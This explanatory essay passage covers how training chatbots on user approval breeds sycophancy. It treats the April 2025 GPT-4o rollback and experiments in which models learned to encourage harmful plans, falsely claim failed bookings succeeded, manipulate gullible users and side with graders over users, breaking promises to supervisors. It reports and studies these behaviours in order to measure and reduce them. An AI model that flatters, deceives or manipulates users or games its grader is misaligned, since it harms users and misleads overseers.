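Training can turn this lean, even if it is too slight for any rater to notice, into a habit that every user encounters. Under the usual KL penalty on drift, with a weight of β, the highest-scoring chatbot's odds of giving the agreeing answer grow by a factor of e^(0.24 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, the factor is 11, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree about 92 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this, and accuracy also earns reward.

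*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why people approve of answers they would reject on reflection. People enjoy having their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences occur, and they can't see everything the chatbot did.

People also approve of wrong answers because they lack time to check them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a chatbot's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the chatbot no better at the tasks, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for computer programs. They wanted correct answers and would presumably have withdrawn their approval had they found the errors.

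### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the chatbot began to praise almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. One user posted the chatbot's enthusiastic response to a joke proposal to sell excrement on a stick. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

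OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

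OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose an honest critique of the café plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and clicks 0.2, the critique scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then favor flattery over the honest critique, even though each answer's score on each signal stayed the same.

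Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

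The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people click thumbs-up on flattering answers during training, they will do the same in the trial.

OpenAI decided by Sunday 27 April that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

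Users helped cause the problem by clicking to rate single answers, each given to one person, but they also helped expose it by comparing screenshots online. Those who did so were judging how the chatbot treated everybody, and its praise meant much less once they learned that it had also praised the excrement business.

The episode is strong evidence that tests based on approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the clicks caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the click signal.

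### Treating susceptible users differently

Williams and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, using separate language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely. In each round, they trained it toward the conversations with especially good feedback and away from those with especially bad feedback. They repeated this until satisfaction stopped rising.

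| Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to return to drugs, violence or theft | Supporting the desire | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, unseen by the user | Not mentioning the error | To say it had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| User is unsure about doing something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
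| User asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model did almost none of this, apart from some bad advice in the third situation. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, particularly for people seeking help with an addiction. So the researchers repeated the first situation with a mixed population. Most users approved of good advice, and a small share were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving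 everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the notes did not call anyone gullible, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, it would get more approval by giving good advice, because the other 98 percent of users prefer it. But it can get even more by treating the gameable 2 percent differently. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70 percent of ordinary users and 30 percent of gameable ones, while encouragement gets one from 20 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of gameable ones. Good advice for everyone earns 69.2 percent approval, and encouragement for everyone earns 21.4 percent. Giving encouragement only to the gameable users, and good advice to the rest, earns 70.4 percent. A developer watching the average would see approval rise by about one point and have no reason to worry.

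As a remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They did make the model look better on safety tests, which is worse than no effect if a developer relies on those tests.

The second remedy used another AI model to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never suspect that such a remark was manipulative, though they would soon discover a missing ticket.

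Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the training. With 2 percent of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Those tests use general questions, which don't contain the cues that set off the behavior. An AI judge that read conversations like the ones used in training could recognize the blatant cases but missed some of the subtle ones.

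Experiments with simulated users don't measure how many real users are gameable, or how strongly they would reward bad advice. The researchers concede that the feedback in their third situation was unrealistic. Paid raters are also harder to exploit this way, because a chatbot usually has no information about them. But commercial chatbots with a memory of past conversations can draw on a good deal of information about their users.

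OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode in part by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with the café owner, who might be furious in two years. But the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy videos shows that a system rewarded over a long period can earn more reward by changing what people want. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable for this result to be very reassuring.

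### What agreement and persuasion do to people

Simulated users also can't show whether sycophancy hurts anyone. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer relying on the signals normally collected would therefore have chosen the version that made people less likely to apologize. However, the researchers measured intentions soon after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether relationships suffered later.

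In separate experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. People considered this chatbot unbiased but thought one that challenged them was highly biased.

Rathje's group also separated two ingredients of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer who kept the pleasant manner and balanced the facts might still end up with a less accurate model. When Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models in 2025 to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, especially when a user sounded sad. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM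 Post-Training* (2026) calls a trait a "hitchhiker" if it spreads during training although the reward doesn't explicitly target it. Something similar seems to have happened with these models' errors, since nobody had trained them to be inaccurate.

Accuracy also fell in a study of persuasion, though no one was trying to lower it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and measured how far people's opinions moved. In one method, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and sent the one rated highest by a reward model trained to predict persuasion. Training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and better instructions by as much as 27 percent, while personalizing messages made much less difference.

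The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Under that instruction, the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of information rather than by the false claims, and a model that has to produce many specific claims probably gets more of them wrong.

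Hackenburg's experiment shows with real people that optimizing for one effect on an audience can damage something the audience would care about if they knew. The people in the conversations had no quick way to tell which claims belonged to the 38 percent. The reward model predicted opinion change, not approval, so the experiment doesn't show that training on thumbs-up clicks makes chatbots less accurate.

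### Reducing sycophancy

Developers can reduce sycophancy if they measure it and train against it. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google showed this on a small scale in 2023. They generated examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim and the correct answer doesn't depend on that opinion. A short round of training on these examples made models less likely to repeat users' opinions, including when users agreed with plainly wrong sums.

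OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy was 69 percent less common in conversations with free users and 75 percent less in those with paying users.

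A reduction that large is probably real, but OpenAI designed both the reward and the tests, so any kind of flattery its scoring overlooks would remain after training and go undetected in testing. Many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Those who complained may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or just its familiarity, but a company that relied on complaints to judge the change would have concluded that it had made its product worse.

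Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest Claude models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than a model from a few months earlier. In a harder test, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations that had already gone wrong with older versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately only 10 percent of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 percent, which suggests that training a model to stop flattering someone is much harder than training it not to start.

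Another approach is to reward good character more broadly. OpenAI built realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. It trained a model on a small amount of this data and found evidence that the benefits can extend to situations outside the training. If so, developers wouldn't need a separate reward to counter each way a model might try to please users.

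### Drifting toward reward and aiming at it

GPT-4o could have become sycophantic without any internal representation of a thumbs-up button. Agreeable answers scored well, so training made them more common. It might have done the same with longer answers or exclamation marks if those had scored well.

A more capable model could instead work out what its grader is, meaning whatever process scores its answers, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

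Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes seeking reward from reward hacking, or proxy gaming. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. It was gaming its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considered faking a test result, but did honest work because it expected the grader to notice, would be seeking reward without gaming it.

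Products tuned on human responses can help explain the kind of proxy gaming that a model drifts into without intending to. Potato chips and commercials have no intentions, and their features survive because people responded to them. This is also the simplest explanation of GPT-4o's behavior, and it seems to fit the models trained by Williams and colleagues too. When the researchers had these models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, although a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what drives its behavior.

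Some people in the product record, such as publishers who design pages for an attention score, knew exactly what was scoring them. But they already wanted money before the score existed, so their behavior can't show whether training would produce a similar aim in a model that started without one. Answering that requires experiments on models.

### Measuring whom a model tries to please

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, separated the two by planting false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts, and trained one copy of a model on documents according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

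grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

The grader favors the style in the first copy's documents, and the users favor it in the second copy's. A large positive gap therefore means that the model follows the grader. The researchers used styles that do not affect quality, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model had no other reason to prefer either.

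One training run of OpenAI's o3 model aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, versions saved later in the run sided more with the grader against users or against OpenAI's leadership. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

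The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty was to its advantage. A developer who looked only at that case would have thought training had improved the model's character.

The method has passed some checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that one open model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to game its rewards. The researchers also trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each one favored.

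The evidence comes from coding tasks and a single run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In some settings, the models often failed to recall the planted facts. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both results may be right, since Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. We won't know how general the trend is until someone repeats the test on other large models.

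Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could rely on habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A lower sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model seeks reward elsewhere.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

To predict which habits training will spread, some researchers have borrowed from population genetics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a language model called Beam forecast the growth of its behaviors from how common each was at the start and how much extra reward it earned. They used the forecasts to choose filters and changes to the reward that suppressed unwanted habits, such as needless formatting. In the simplest version of such a model:

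final log-odds = starting log-odds + k × a × T

Log-odds are log[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the share of answers that show the behavior. Here a is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives, T is the amount of training during which it earns that extra reward, and k depends on the training method.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a fuller framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, addresses reward-seeking directly, with the hypothesis that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

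The simple formula shows why. Suppose 1 answer in 100 uses a narrow trick that works on only one kind of task, while 1 in 1,000 involves working out what the grader wants, which works on every kind. Let k × a × T be 10 for the whole run. If the run uses only one kind of task, either habit alone would spread to more than 95 percent of answers. If the developer splits the same run among ten kinds of task, the narrow trick gets a tenth of the training and reaches less than 3 percent of answers to its own kind of task. Working out what the grader wants still reaches about 96 percent.

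This is awkward for developers, because variety is otherwise a good defense against narrow tricks. But the prediction also depends on which other strategies score well across training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to aim at reward or something similar, partly because developers can help better motives score nearly as well. One technique is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to ignore instructions. Doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, and trying to please graders scores better only where they make mistakes.
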